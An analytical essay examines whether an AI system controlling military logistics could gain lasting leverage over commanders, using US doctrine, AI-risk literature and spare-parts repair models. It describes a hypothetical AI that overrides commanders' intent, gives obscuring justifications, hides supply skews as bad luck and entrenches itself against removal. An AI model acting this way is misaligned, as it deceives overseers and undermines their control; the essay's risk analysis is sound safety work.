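# Control of military logistics as a source of leverage for AI systems

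## What military sustainment is and who decides on it

Military sustainment means keeping an armed force able to fight over time. It includes food, fuel, munitions, spare parts, repair, transport and medical care. A shortage of any of these can put whole units out of action even if the enemy has not destroyed them. Armed forces have begun to use AI systems to forecast demand, schedule repairs and route supplies. An AI system with authority over supply could gain leverage, which is the ability to change what others do because they depend on something it controls. Whether this leverage would last longer than the leverage from controlling a weapon depends on what that authority consists of and who holds it now.

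*Joint Logistics* (2023), the Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual for operations in which several armed services fight together, is the central US text on military sustainment. It defines sustainment as logistics plus personnel services, provided to "maintain and prolong operations until mission accomplishment". It defines logistics more narrowly, as "planning and executing the movement and support of forces". Roughly, sustainment is the goal and the resources, and logistics is the activity that uses the resources to achieve the goal. The manual lists a clearer distinction between the two terms among its changes from the 2019 edition, which suggests that officers had been confusing them.

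Logistics has seven core functions: supply, maintenance, engineering, health services, deployment and distribution, operational contract support, and logistics services. Deployment and distribution means moving forces and then moving what they need. Operational contract support means buying from private firms in the field, and logistics services include meals, water and laundry. Most of these functions involve allocation, which means dividing a scarce supply among units that all want it. For example, if twenty damaged vehicles are waiting for one repair bay, somebody has to decide which goes in first. Sustainment authority is the power to decide who receives supplies, repairs and transport, in what order and when, and it matters mainly when these are scarce.

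### Days of supply and culmination

Days of supply is the length of time a unit can operate on the stocks it already holds, calculated as stock divided by daily use. A hypothetical brigade with 300,000 litres of diesel that burns 100,000 a day has three days of supply. If deliveries bring in 60,000 litres a day, the stock shrinks by 40,000 a day and lasts seven and a half days. If someone cuts deliveries to 20,000 litres a day, it lasts three and three-quarter days. Whoever sets the deliveries therefore strongly influences how long the brigade can keep operating, though its stock would last three days even with no deliveries.

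US commanders use the measure to judge whether an operation is feasible, and the military uses it to decide how much fuel to store abroad. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Bulk Petroleum and Water Doctrine* (2016), the Joint Staff and the Pentagon's fuel agency draft guidelines every two years on how many days the war reserves should cover before resupply from a secure source can begin, and the Secretary of Defense's office approves them. The reserves can run out sooner than planned, because some of the fuel in any depot only fills the pipes or lies below the tank's suction line, where pumps can't reach it, and because heavy fighting can push daily use well above the planned rate.

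An attacking force reaches culmination when it no longer has the means to continue its attack, an idea that goes back to the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz. Casualties and exhaustion can cause culmination, as can a lack of fuel. The force may still be able to defend the ground it holds.

The Russian advance on Kyiv in 2022 showed that a large force can stall with most of its weapons intact. At the end of February, satellite images showed a column of vehicles about 64 kilometres long on the roads north-west of the city. It came almost to a stop some 30 kilometres from the centre, parts of it dispersed in the second week of March, and by early April Russia had withdrawn its forces from the area. US officials at the time blamed shortages of fuel and food along with Ukrainian resistance, while the British Ministry of Defence cited resistance, breakdowns and congestion. These causes are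 hard to separate, because fuel trucks cannot get forward on a jammed road and vehicles without fuel add to the jam, so the column is weaker evidence of what a fuel shortage alone can do.

Planners have not always taken the possibility of a fuel shortage seriously. In 2008, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that every service assumed it would always have enough fuel in the combat simulations the board looked at. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reprint this finding in their fuel manual.

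### One fuel request from forecast to delivery

Fuel is a good example because the military uses far more of it than of other supplies. The 2016 manual describes the route a request takes, although the Pentagon has since changed some of the offices involved. Suppose an armoured brigade is preparing to attack.

The decisions begin with a forecast, long before the brigade asks for anything. Army planners in the theatre (the region of operations) estimate its needs from the number of troops, the numbers and types of vehicles and aircraft, the dates of deployment, and the expected intensity and length of the fighting. They send the estimate to the joint petroleum office, a fuel staff that works for the theatre's commander. That office combines it with the other services' estimates, validates the result and passes it to DLA Energy, the fuel arm of the Defense Logistics Agency, which looks for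 sources and draws up a support plan. Contracts, storage and trucks all depend on the forecast, and if it underestimates a brigade's needs, the brigade may not find out until months later.

*Priority* comes next. During operations, the brigade normally requests fuel from the theatre sustainment command, an army headquarters. Planners there and at the headquarters below it schedule deliveries based on the free storage space at the destination, the trucks and pipelines available, and what customers have requested or plan to use. In a shortage, scheduling becomes a choice between units, and the petroleum office directs the allocation based on the commander's guidance.

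A service or command that objects to its share of fuel from DLA Energy can appeal to the Joint Materiel Priorities and Allocation Board, which acts for the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and meets only in extreme situations such as a worldwide fuel shortage. The service or command has to supply figures on current inventories, expected resupply and the effect on operations. The appeal therefore relies on much the same kind of data as the original allocation, and if those data are wrong, the board may repeat the mistake.

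Somebody must then approve a *release from stock*. The military draws on operating stocks to meet routine demand and holds additional war reserves for the first phase of a conflict. In an emergency, the theatre's petroleum office may release or reallocate fuel from the war reserve. A subordinate petroleum office can recommend a release. When stocks are about to fall into the reserve, that office must warn the Joint Staff and the theatre's office, and give them a plan and a date for refilling the reserve.

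*Transport* is the last decision, and without it a depot's supplies don't reach the brigade. The navy brings fuel as far as the high-water mark, the army normally carries it overland, and the air force flies it to remote places. Pipelines are often the cheapest method, trucks are more flexible, and aircraft are a last resort because flying fuel uses airlift needed for other things. The petroleum office can order fuel moved by any service's transport. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that a subordinate office cannot account for ground fuel unless someone reports every completed delivery and every diversion on the way.

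At each of these points, a staff officer or planner usually prepares the choice, and a commander makes it or lets the staff's choice stand. Joint Staff J7's *Sustainment Insights and Best Practices Focus Paper* (2022), based on its training experts' observations of headquarters at work, describes the sustainment staff as advisers to the commander on priorities and allocation. Larger headquarters divide the work among several boards, with one to ration transport within the theatre, another for construction and others for contracts.

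### Who holds the decisions in the United States

No single body controls the whole route. The armed services (the army, navy, air force and others) have the legal duty to supply, equip and maintain their own forces, and they keep most of that duty even when those forces fight under a joint commander. They also run most repair, from field workshops to large depots.

The Defense Logistics Agency buys and stores goods that several services use. It manages spare parts, runs a worldwide network of distribution centres and owns bulk fuel until it is sold. The fuel often sits on bases that others run, so the agency has less control over it than ownership suggests. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the agency needed agreements with about 500 installations to settle each side's rights and responsibilities. As of October 2022, it had 10 agreements and no plan for reaching the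 rest.

US Transportation Command moves people and cargo between theatres by air, land and sea. In 2023 it also became the Pentagon's single manager for global bulk fuel, according to Gay's DLA Energy news item *Global bulk fuel management and delivery team awarded for excellence* (2024). The shipping news site gCaptain called this a significant departure from how the department usually handles commodities, and said the aim was to coordinate the many organisations in the fuel supply chain so that regional commanders get what they need. Transportation Command now coordinates fuel priorities worldwide, while the Defense Logistics Agency still manages much of the supply.

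A combatant commander is the senior officer in charge of all US forces assigned to a region, such as Europe, or to a worldwide function. Regional commanders set the priorities within their theatres. When two of them want the same scarce resource, the Secretary of Defense can decide between them. The military also relies on private firms for logistics, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff expect that this reliance may rise to as much as 80 per cent in long stabilisation missions.

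The division has long drawn complaints. In a 2006 study of the navy's part in joint logistics for the Center for Naval Analyses, Streicher and Steeples noted that the law gives logistics authority to both the services and the combatant commanders, and reported a concern about overlap and duplicated effort. The overlap can also work as a safeguard, because an official who wanted to withhold fuel from one unit would probably need several organisations to cooperate or fail to notice. If those organisations all relied on the same software for forecasts and stock figures, the software could weaken this safeguard even without any formal power.

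### Directive authority for logistics

The closest thing in US law to a single authority over sustainment is the combatant commander's directive authority for logistics. It is based on section 164 of Title 10 of the US Code, which gives the commander "authoritative direction over all aspects of military operations, joint training, and logistics" to the extent that the command's missions require it.

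In peacetime, legislation, budgets and Pentagon policy all limit the combatant commander's power over logistics. If a service's component commander says that these limits prevent him from carrying out a logistics order, the dispute normally goes to the military department concerned and, if it isn't settled there, to the Secretary of Defense. The power is much wider in a crisis or war, when the combatant commander may "use all facilities and supplies of all forces assigned" to the command, and can take fuel from the air force's stocks to keep an army brigade moving. Officers call this cross-levelling. Only the combatant commander can order it within a joint force, and it covers only items that the services have in common.

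The Joint Chiefs of Staff attach further limits:

- The authority covers forces assigned to the command. For forces attached to it for a particular mission, the President or the Secretary of Defense has to extend it.
- The services remain responsible for their own logistics, and the commander should consult them before using the power.
- The commander should keep an account of what one service gave up to another, so that someone can repay it.
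- It includes no power to sign contracts for the US government.
- The commander cannot delegate or transfer it, with one exception. A subordinate joint commander or the commander of a service component may take over responsibility for common logistics tasks, within a function and scope that the combatant commander formally sets out.

The last limit matters most for AI, because only commanders can receive this delegation and nothing in the rule provides for giving it to a program. A system could still shape the decisions if officers routinely sign what it proposes, but the officers would keep the legal authority and the responsibility.

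A commander can have legal authority over logistics and still be unable to use it. *Logistics and the Combatant Commander*, a paper the Association of the United States Army published during the Iraq war, collected military assessments that described an "inability to execute directive authority for logistics" and commanders who could not see requirements and respond to them. No joint organisation existed to carry out their orders across the services. Those assessments are old, and commanders can now run logistics through an enlarged staff or set up a joint logistics command under one of the services. But in 2023 the Joint Chiefs of Staff still described the available software tools as "flawed and incomplete". A commander who cannot see where the fuel is will struggle to redirect it, whatever the statute allows. Better software would make the existing legal authority easier to use.

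### How much a system decides

A program can take part in these decisions at three levels of delegation. It may only advise, for example by ranking fuel requests that an officer must approve before anything moves. It may act unless a person overrides it, so that the trucks leave at six o'clock if nobody has stopped them. Or it may act alone, releasing and dispatching fuel without waiting for review. The level applies to each decision, so it can vary within a single request. The same software might forecast demand on its own, schedule trucks subject to override, and only advise on opening the war reserve. A claim that "AI runs the supply chain" therefore means little unless it specifies which decisions are delegated and at what level.

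Control of a single weapon or a single engagement is narrower than control of sustainment. Controlling a weapon, such as a missile battery or an armed drone, means deciding whether, when and at what it fires. Controlling an engagement means directing one side's forces in a particular fight, including their movements and fire, until the fight ends.

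## The argument that logistics authority gives lasting leverage

A hypothetical case about a defence ministry shows why handing sustainment authority to an AI system might be risky. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), which includes the case, examines whether outsiders could use public information to detect AI systems operating outside human control. The researchers interviewed 14 specialists, in fields from AI security to human-rights investigation, and worked through two cases. In one, an AI agent (a system that plans and carries out tasks in many steps) escapes from its developer and gathers computing power and money. In the other, the agent doesn't need to escape because an institution has already given it the access it uses.

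### Six months in a defence ministry

The ministry hires an AI vendor to run an autonomous system for logistics and resource allocation across its supply chains. The system gets access to inventory databases, procurement, transport networks and budget allocation tools. Under economic and geopolitical pressure, the ministry deploys it quickly, with little red-teaming (testing by people who try to make a system fail). The system pursues its efficiency targets aggressively. It begins rerouting supplies based on its own threat assessments and making purchases that depart from commanders' intentions. When officials ask about this, it gives justifications that satisfy them for the moment but obscure how much it is deciding alone.

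Over six months, the supply chains come to depend on the system's choices, and officials struggle to override them without disrupting operations. Then a real supply disruption occurs. The system's rerouting has left critical forward positions short of supplies, which weakens a force in the field. The ministry finds out only once fighting is under way, when the supply chains rely on the system too heavily for officials to undo that quickly.

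Bollinger and colleagues consider this the more pressing of their two cases because it "requires no capability that does not already exist". Companies have sold AI agents since late 2025. As a small-scale precedent, they cite an Amazon Web Services outage in December 2025, when a coding agent decided that the most efficient way to fix a routine bug was to delete and rebuild the live system. The service was down for 13 hours. They also cite a collection of public reports of deployed AI systems deceiving users or ignoring instructions.

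The outage is good evidence that an agent with legitimate access can do damage by pursuing its task too literally. It's weaker evidence for the rest of the story, because outages are obvious and this one was over within a day. The ministry's trouble comes from six months of drift that nobody recognises and a system that nobody can easily override.

Outsiders would struggle to detect such a drift. The ministry authorised all the system's access, so there is no break-in to trace, and the harm may build up without any single event to investigate. Detecting it requires judging whether the system's decisions still match what commanders want, which takes internal records of their intent, the system's recommendations and the results. An outside analyst might see contracts concentrating on fewer suppliers, budgets departing from stated strategy, or amendments that gradually widen the system's remit.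 Procurement records often go back decades and provide a baseline, but Bollinger and colleagues think public sources are unlikely to reveal the compromise directly.

### Harm without leverage

The story ends with an undersupplied force, which is serious harm but doesn't show the AI gaining influence over anyone. No commander changes a plan to stay in the system's favour, and the system makes no demands and is no better placed at the end than at the start. According to Bollinger and colleagues, the agent is trying to succeed at its task, not to compromise the ministry. They do describe an escalation in which such a system starts acquiring outside computing power, network access or money, but this would give it resources of its own rather than leverage over commanders.

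A hostile quartermaster who cuts off a brigade's fuel has leverage because he can offer to restore it in return for something. A burst pipeline can cut off the fuel just as completely, but it has no leverage. The ministry's system makes decisions, but it is still like the pipeline because nothing the commanders do in response serves any aim of the system's.

Being hard to remove doesn't amount to leverage either. Many organisations have an old payroll program that they can't afford to replace, but the program has no influence over anyone.

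### The argument in six premises

To get from the ministry's trouble to lasting leverage for an AI system, the argument needs six premises:

1. Units without supplies soon cannot fight.
2. An AI system would have real discretion over allocation.
3. It could skew the allocation without anyone noticing in time.
4. Taking the authority back would be slow or costly.
5. Whoever can deny supplies can turn that power into influence over commanders.
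6. This influence outlasts what control of a single weapon or engagement would give.

Premises 1 to 4 together describe a hard-to-remove ability to do damage, and the ministry story illustrates all four. The story doesn't address premise 5, which links the damage to leverage, or premise 6, which makes the comparison with weapons.

### Premises 1 and 2: need and discretion

Military writers rarely dispute that supply limits what a force can do. *Autonomy, Robotics, and Predictive Analytics*, an essay from the US Military Academy's Modern War Institute, holds that supply determines "first and foremost" what a strategy can attempt. *The Changing Character of Supply*, the institute's essay on systems warfare, describes how an attacker can paralyse an enemy by cutting the links between its troops, weapons, resources and leaders.

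The word "soon" in premise 1 is doubtful, because units can live off their stocks for a while, borrow from their neighbours, strip parts from wrecks and buy some supplies locally. A weaker version of the premise still holds: a unit short of one critical item can't carry out the operation it planned, even if it can hold its ground. For some items, such as interceptor missiles, the neighbours are unlikely to have any to spare. An allocator's power would therefore be greatest over scarce goods with no substitute. For most other goods, the delay before a shortage takes effect gives commanders some time to react, and supply models can be used to estimate that delay.

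It is harder to establish that an AI system would have discretion over logistics. CSET's *Beyond Targeting*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, examined military processes that AI could support, including the 72-hour cycle for planning daily air sorties. It found that the main obstacle was access to data, not the software. Individual units hold much of the data these tools need, often in slides or in spreadsheets that only one unit uses. Authority can be just as scattered. Walton College's *The Army Doesn't Need Better Logistics AI*, from the University of Arkansas's business school, warns that if many nodes control replenishment and each reacts on its own under stress, AI "will simply accelerate volatility". A system without data on stocks can decide little about them, and US law reserves directive authority for logistics to commanders in any case.

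But the armed forces are trying to remove some of these obstacles. A Defense Logistics Agency article discusses an army concept in which automated data flows trigger replenishment as units consume supplies, and proposes extending these flows to suppliers. Fragmented data could even increase a system's discretion. If forty units keep their figures in separate spreadsheets, the program that merges them contains the only complete picture, and an officer who doubts its ranking has nothing to check it against.

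That officer would still have to sign, but *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a paper on language models in military decision-making, argues that growing reliance on decision-support systems erodes people's critical judgement and that faster decision cycles leave less time to deliberate. The paper draws on psychological research into framing and on studies of people working with AI. None of the research it cites for this point deals with supply officers, so the evidence makes such erosion plausible in logistics but does not measure it there. Bollinger and colleagues similarly conclude, in several strands of their research, that as agents prove useful, operators review their outputs less critically and gradually hand over authority they never meant to give. A system that formally only advises could therefore gain real discretion without any change in the law.

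### Premises 3 and 4: concealment and recovery

A commander whose unit runs out of fuel will complain, and somebody can measure what is left at the depot, so it is hard to see how any system could secretly withhold fuel from a unit.

The system might hide the reason for a shortage. Bad roads, enemy strikes and poor forecasts constantly cause shortages in war, and the suspected system would often supply both the stock figures and the explanation. The skew could also be slight, with one corps waiting a little longer than another for spare parts, month after month, and each decision may be defensible on its own.

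But to stay hidden, the system would have to keep any skew in supplies small enough to pass for bad luck, which would limit its effect. A skew large enough to stop an offensive would be likely to prompt an inquiry. The system would have the most influence when stocks are already low and a battle is close, because a modest shortfall then matters and nobody has time to investigate it.

The case for irreversibility (premise 4) comes from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect AI systems to begin with emails and administrative tasks and end up managing supply chains too large for any human to handle. They expect that by then people will have lost the skills to take over, and essential infrastructure "cannot be disentangled from AI without risking collapse". A military that removed its AI would be outmatched, so governments would feel forced to keep it.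 In this account, people give power to AI systems through small decisions that each save time or money, without any system seizing it. Hendrycks had earlier suggested that some systems might speed this up on purpose. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a survey of the field, quotes his warning that "especially savvy agents will enmesh themselves in essential functions" such as power grids and financial systems, which would make them harder to deactivate.

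But depending on AI in general is different from depending on one AI system. An army that can't do without scheduling software can still switch to a competitor's program, just as a city that can't do without electricity can change its supplier. Hendrycks and colleagues give a good reason why a military wouldn't go back to paper, but they don't show that it would keep using a particular system after officers had caught it skewing deliveries.

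Armies also have a reason to keep their manual methods, since a force that expects to lose its networks in war has to be able to move fuel without them. The Strategist's *Good in principle, but China's new military AI logistics are themselves targets* (2026), an article from an Australian defence think tank, points out that automated logistics needs uninterrupted data flows between sensors, planners and dispersed units, which makes it vulnerable to jamming and hacking.

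The best reply to both objections is that switching away from the AI system takes time. A replacement program needs access to the same databases, a contract, testing and trained staff, and a commander in the middle of an offensive may prefer a biased allocation to a week of confusion. As a rule of thumb, premise 4 holds if recovery takes longer than the units' stocks last. Organisations that have lost their supplies or their logistics software offer some evidence on whether it does.

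### Premises 5 and 6: from denial to lasting influence

Someone who controls logistics can keep a brigade from attacking by withholding fuel, but that control doesn't let them order an attack, choose its target or fire a weapon. Someone who controls a weapon can do at least some of these things.

An allocator also has a positive power, because it decides who gets supplies. Suppose one division could attack in the north and another in the south, but there is fuel for only one. If the system has already sent the fuel south, the offensive will probably happen there, and the general may well believe that he chose it. Over time, commanders might also learn what kinds of request the system tends to fill and plan accordingly. If the system was steering towards something, this would give it leverage without any threat. The leverage would be coarse, limited to choosing among plans that commanders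 were already willing to carry out.

Another objection is that people still have to drive the trucks and repair the vehicles, and they could refuse. Much of the writing on AI and power relies on human refusal as a safeguard. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, say it helps keep governments tied to human values, since soldiers and police can refuse certain orders. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) credits human control with averting nuclear war, and asks whether AI systems in charge of dangerous weapons would leave room for disobedience.

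Drivers and mechanics are badly placed to provide this safeguard. A soldier ordered to fire on a crowd knows what the order means, but a driver ordered to take diesel to one depot instead of another sees an ordinary day's work, and would have a reason to refuse only if somebody showed him the pattern. Automation could also remove some of these people. Walton College's *Moving With Less Exposure* proposes a distribution network that doesn't need a human in every vehicle, to spare crews the dangerous last leg to the front. The Modern War Institute essay on autonomy describes a fictional scenario in which logisticians in Darwin, Australia, send supplies to the Philippines with uncrewed systems. Most armies will still need drivers for some time. Drivers offer much more protection against an open threat than against a hidden skew in deliveries, because once officers have discovered a problem,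 drivers can ignore the schedule and follow orders given over the radio.

An open threat would probably go badly for the system. If it announced that it would withhold ammunition until commanders met some demand, they would know it was deliberately causing an otherwise puzzling shortage. Officers would revoke its permissions, telephone the depots and dispatch trucks themselves.

This puts premises 3 and 5 in tension. Secrecy protects the system but rules out bargaining, since a commander can't give in to a demand he has never heard. Bargaining reveals the demand, and its success then depends on how hard the system is to remove. The system could hide its aim while dependence grows and make its demand only when removal has become too difficult. But this would take an aim that stays stable for months and good judgement about when to act. Premise 5 is the weakest of the six for an AI acting on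 its own.

On premise 6, a missile strike takes minutes and cannot be reversed, while a cut in deliveries takes days to have an effect and a commander may be able to restore them. A single engagement can also settle a conflict for years. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when these could keep other forces from intervening. Control of fuel deliveries might be of little use in a coup that is over in a day, because loyal units could drive to the capital on the fuel already in their tanks.

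These objections are about lasting effects, but premise 6 is about lasting leverage. A missile can destroy a building permanently, but it can be fired only once. Units need fuel again every few days, and the authority to allocate it gives as much leverage each time. A missile battery also depends on the supply system for reloads and repairs. And other forces can attack a rogue battery, whereas an army that bombed its own supply system would run short of food.

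All this suggests that sustainment authority lasts longer than control of a weapon as long as nobody challenges it. Durability, however, is how long leverage lasts once others notice it and try to end it. Unlike a weapons battery, a scheduling program cannot shoot at the people who come to switch it off. Its only defence is the disruption its removal would cause, so premise 6 depends largely on premise 4. The comparison also works best for conventional weapons, since states have drawn leverage from nuclear weapons for decades without firing them.

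### What the AI-risk literature says about support functions

A report by the research organisation Forethought examines how a small group could use AI to seize control of a state. It covers AI workforces that obey a single leader, systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to powerful AI. Its military scenarios involve autonomous weapons, hacking and strategic advice, but it never discusses military logistics.

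Two of its points still apply to logistics. Even dictators today need other people to run the army, the government and the economy, and replacing those people with AI could make strikes ineffective. This applies to mechanics and dock workers as much as to soldiers. Forethought also describes a scenario in which most officers rely on the same AI adviser, and coup plotters hack it to tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. A shared logistics system could mislead officers in a similar way, for example by reporting that the units loyal to the government have no fuel.

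Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could gradually lose control of their institutions without any AI system seeking power. Governments and economies serve people partly because they need people's work, and that need shrinks as AI takes over the work. The paper describes firms handing supply-chain decisions to AI because competitors that do so have an advantage. Its discussion of security covers how armies and police might refuse orders, but not how an army gets its fuel and spare parts. The argument could be extended to military sustainment, since a state that needs loaders and drivers has to keep them reasonably content. But people could lose influence this way without any AI system gaining a hold over commanders, so the paper supports premise 4 more than premise 5.

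*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. That assumption looks doubtful for military logistics, where a conspicuous failure like the ministry's could easily interrupt adoption.

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) studies civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts that don't pit great powers against each other. It defines deployment as integrating AI into critical infrastructure "such as military command, logistics, and intelligence". The paper suggests that war pushes governments to deploy AI hastily and to grant it more information, power and autonomy, and that such decisions are hard to reverse once infrastructure depends on AI. Outside monitors would then struggle to see what a system does in a war zone, attribute a failure to it, and find anyone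 with the access and jurisdiction to shut it down.

Kempkey and colleagues also give reasons to doubt this. Governments at war may prefer to deploy reliable systems slowly, because a failure in battle can be devastating. AI might also improve record keeping and reduce corruption. They call the link between such wars and loss of control the most speculative of their three hypotheses and don't try to quantify it. Apart from the definition, their analysis of loss of control mentions logistics only in passing. Premise 6 depends on a comparison between a system that allocates fuel and one that selects targets, which they don't make.

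Hendrycks and colleagues describe AI running vast supply chains in the civilian economy. Bollinger and colleagues consider a supply chain inside a defence ministry, but discuss only the damage. None of these works examines whether control over military supplies can give an AI system influence over commanders.

### Who would hold the leverage

The premises refer to an AI system, but the leverage could belong to the system, a person who directs it or the vendor that provides it.

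For the AI itself to hold this leverage, it would need an aim beyond its assigned task that influence over commanders would advance. Pursuing an efficiency target too hard wouldn't be enough. The system would also be in a weak bargaining position, because officers could promise it whatever it wanted and switch it off as soon as the trucks were moving, and no court or ally would hold them to the promise.

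A person who directs the system has his own aims and can make demands discreetly. A senior official could set the priorities so that units under friendly commanders get fuel first, then let other commanders know how to move up the list. Officials could do this long before computers existed, but they usually needed accomplices. Someone who controlled software shared by all the supply organisations might need very few, and he could blame the algorithm. Forethought's concern about AI that obeys a single leader therefore applies to AI that manages supplies as well as to robot soldiers. But the person is easier to remove than the software. His superiors can dismiss or arrest him, and his successor will then set the system's priorities.

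The vendor's leverage comes instead from its ability to threaten to raise the price, stop the updates or end the service, so it doesn't need to decide which brigade gets fuel. This leverage depends heavily on premise 4 and hardly at all on premises 2 and 3. An open demand also wouldn't expose a vendor the way it would expose a rogue system, because companies routinely make demands in contract negotiations. If the vendor is foreign, its government may be able to use the same threat. Freethink's *Cheap AI is causing a power shift in the world's militaries* says that a military using another country's AI is in effect "replacing its entire management team with foreign software". This is an exaggeration for a program that only schedules trucks, but it becomes more accurate as the military delegates more decisions.

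Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent providers. It adds that this won't help if all the providers build on AI from a single developer, because that developer could still compromise every one of them. In logistics, several vendors could each run part of the supply system, but a commander who wants to move fuel between services needs a common record of all the stocks. The vendor that maintained this record would still be difficult to replace.

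## What models of supply and repair show

Since the 1960s, air forces have used mathematical models to decide how many spare parts to buy and where to keep them. The same models can help an analyst estimate how much an allocator could hurt a squadron by sending its parts elsewhere, how soon the harm would appear, and how visible it would be.

### The repair pipeline

Many aircraft parts are too expensive to throw away when they break. Mechanics take the broken part off, fit a spare if they have one, and send the broken one for repair. The parts in repair or on their way back make up the repair pipeline. If no spare is in stock, the mechanics' request becomes a backorder, and an aircraft stands idle until a part arrives.

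The basic formula comes from a theorem about queues that C. Palm published in 1938 in a study of telephone busy signals. *Models and Techniques for Recoverable Item Stockage* (Hillestad and Carrillo, 1980), a technical note for the research organisation RAND, applies it to spare parts. If parts fail at random, at a constant average rate, and the workshop always has the capacity to repair another, the number of parts in the repair pipeline follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of independent random events. Its mean, *m*, is the failure rate multiplied by the average repair time. In the long run, how widely repair times vary does not affect the distribution.

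If a squadron owns *s* spares and *X* parts are in the pipeline, it has a backorder whenever *X* is larger than *s*. The expected number of backorders is

*m* · P(*X* ≥ *s*) − *s* · P(*X* ≥ *s* + 1).

One more spare reduces this number by P(*X* ≥ *s* + 1), the chance that the squadron is already short, so each spare reduces it by less than the one before.

Sherbrooke (1966), in *METRIC*, extended the formula from one base to many bases that share a central depot. A base repairs some broken parts itself and sends the rest to the depot, which ships a replacement if it has one. Otherwise the base waits. The average time to get a part back therefore includes the wait at the depot, so whoever runs the depot can lengthen that time without touching the base's own stock. For a given depot stock, Sherbrooke's program assigns spares one at a time, each to the base where it will prevent the most backorders.

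By 1980 the US Air Force was using similar methods to manage millions of dollars' worth of parts. *Operations & Supply Chain Management* (2025), a survey of the field, calls METRIC a pivotal development and lists later versions that relax its assumptions.

### Two squadrons and twenty spares

Two hypothetical squadrons, northern and southern, have 24 aircraft each. In each squadron, a certain part fails on average once every two days and takes 20 days to repair, so *m* = 0.5 × 20 = 10. The two squadrons share 20 spares.

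With ten spares each, P(*X* ≥ 10) is 0.542 and P(*X* ≥ 11) is 0.417. The expected number of backorders is 10 × 0.542 − 10 × 0.417, or about 1.25. If each missing part grounds one aircraft, a squadron has on average 22.75 of its 24 aircraft fit to fly, an operational availability (the share of equipment fit for use) of about 95 per cent.

If the allocator instead gives the northern squadron 14 spares and the southern squadron six, availability rises to 99 per cent in the northern squadron and falls to 83 per cent in the southern, which then has about four aircraft grounded instead of one. If the allocator also lets the southern squadron's repairs take 40 days, its *m* doubles to 20 and its availability falls to about 42 per cent, with 14 aircraft grounded for lack of this one part.

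Repair time has the larger effect of the two. If the southern squadron kept its ten spares and only its repairs slowed to 40 days, it would still fall to 58 per cent. An allocator could cause this delay by moving the squadron's parts down the workshop's queue, without shipping anything to anyone else.

Destroying one aircraft would lower the availability of a squadron of 24 by about four percentage points. The uneven split of spares lowers the southern squadron's availability by about 12 points, and the split and the slow repairs together reduce it by 53. In this example, control over parts and repairs does more damage than most single shots would. The damage is temporary, though, because an aircraft that lacks a part can fly again once someone finds one.

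### Why scarcity matters

The same skew does far less harm when spares are plentiful. In each row below, the allocator starts from an even split and moves four spares from the southern squadron to the northern one. The last column shows the total number of grounded aircraft in both squadrons.

| Spares in all | Southern availability, even split | After losing four spares | Cost in points | Aircraft grounded in both squadrons |
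|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 79.0% | 62.5% | 16.5 | 10.1, then 10.8 |
| 20 | 94.8% | 82.9% | 11.9 | 2.5, then 4.3 |
| 30 | 99.6% | 96.5% | 3.1 | 0.2, then 0.8 |
| 40 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 0.2 | 0.0, then 0.1 |

With 30 spares, losing four hurts the southern squadron less than losing one aircraft. With 40, the loss would make almost no difference. An allocator therefore gets most of its power from shortage, and a ministry can remove much of it by buying more parts.

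In the last column, where spares are very scarce, the northern squadron gains almost as many aircraft as the southern squadron loses. A headquarters that watched only the total number of grounded aircraft would see it rise from 10.1 to 10.8, while the southern squadron lost a sixth of its strength.

DRIVE (Distribution and Repair in Variable Environments), a program that the US Air Force was introducing in the early 1990s, behaved in much the same way. It ranked repairs and shipments of spare parts by how much each would raise the chance that a unit met its target for available aircraft. In *Using Air Force Operational Priorities to Set Aircraft Availability Targets in DRIVE*, a Logistics Management Institute report, Eichorn (1993) used data on 41 electronic parts of the F-16 fighter at 40 bases to test what happened when officers changed the targets.

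Eichorn raised the wartime availability target at five bases from 85 to 100 per cent and let the program distribute parts for two 15-day periods. Projected availability at those bases on day 30 of a war rose from 79.7 to 88.6 per cent, and their grounded aircraft fell from about 69 to 39. Grounded aircraft at the other bases with wartime missions rose from 337 to 365, and the total across all 40 bases stayed at about 425.

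When he favoured 17 bases instead of five, the figure for the remaining wartime bases fell from 56.7 to 50.0 per cent. The drop was larger, from 61.1 to 50.4 per cent, when the program could also take parts back from bases that already had them.

A further test used a wider set of parts and smaller differences in targets: 81 per cent for units unlikely to fight, 85 for the middle group and 89 for those likely to fight. The effect was small. At one base with the lower target, the expected number of grounded aircraft rose from 2.9 to 3.6. Eichorn's main explanation was that most bases already had enough spares to exceed their targets. These results come from simulations, but they are consistent with the two-squadron example on how much scarcity matters.

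### How long a change takes to show

Palm's theorem describes a repair pipeline in a steady state. Hillestad and Carrillo extended it to changing failure rates and repair times, because a squadron going to war may break far more parts before its repair equipment has been flown in. *Palm's Theorem for Nonstationary Processes* (Crawford, 1981) also extended it to scenarios with abrupt changes. The basic method in both is to count every part that has failed and is still in repair.

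Suppose every repair takes exactly 20 days, and from day 0 the allocator slows the southern squadron's repairs so that each newly broken part comes back 40 days after it breaks. For the first 20 days nobody can see any difference, because parts that broke before day 0 still come back on time and parts that broke later wouldn't have been due yet. From day 20 the number of overdue parts grows. A squadron with six spares stays at 83 per cent until day 20, falls to about 62 per cent by day 30 and reaches 42 per cent on day 40.

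Recovery is just as slow. If a commander restores 20-day repairs on day 60, the parts already in the workshop still take 40 days. The squadron sees no improvement until day 80 and recovers fully only on day 100. Its six spares would last 12 days if nothing came back from repair. In this example, recovery therefore takes longer than the stocks last, as the premise about slow recovery (premise 4) requires.

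A commander can shorten the wait by speeding up work on the parts already in repair. On day 60, about ten of them have been there for more than 20 days. If they are sitting on a shelf because the software ranked them last, mechanics might finish them within days. But the workshop would have to do these repairs on top of its normal work, and if it lacks test equipment or people, someone else's parts will wait instead.

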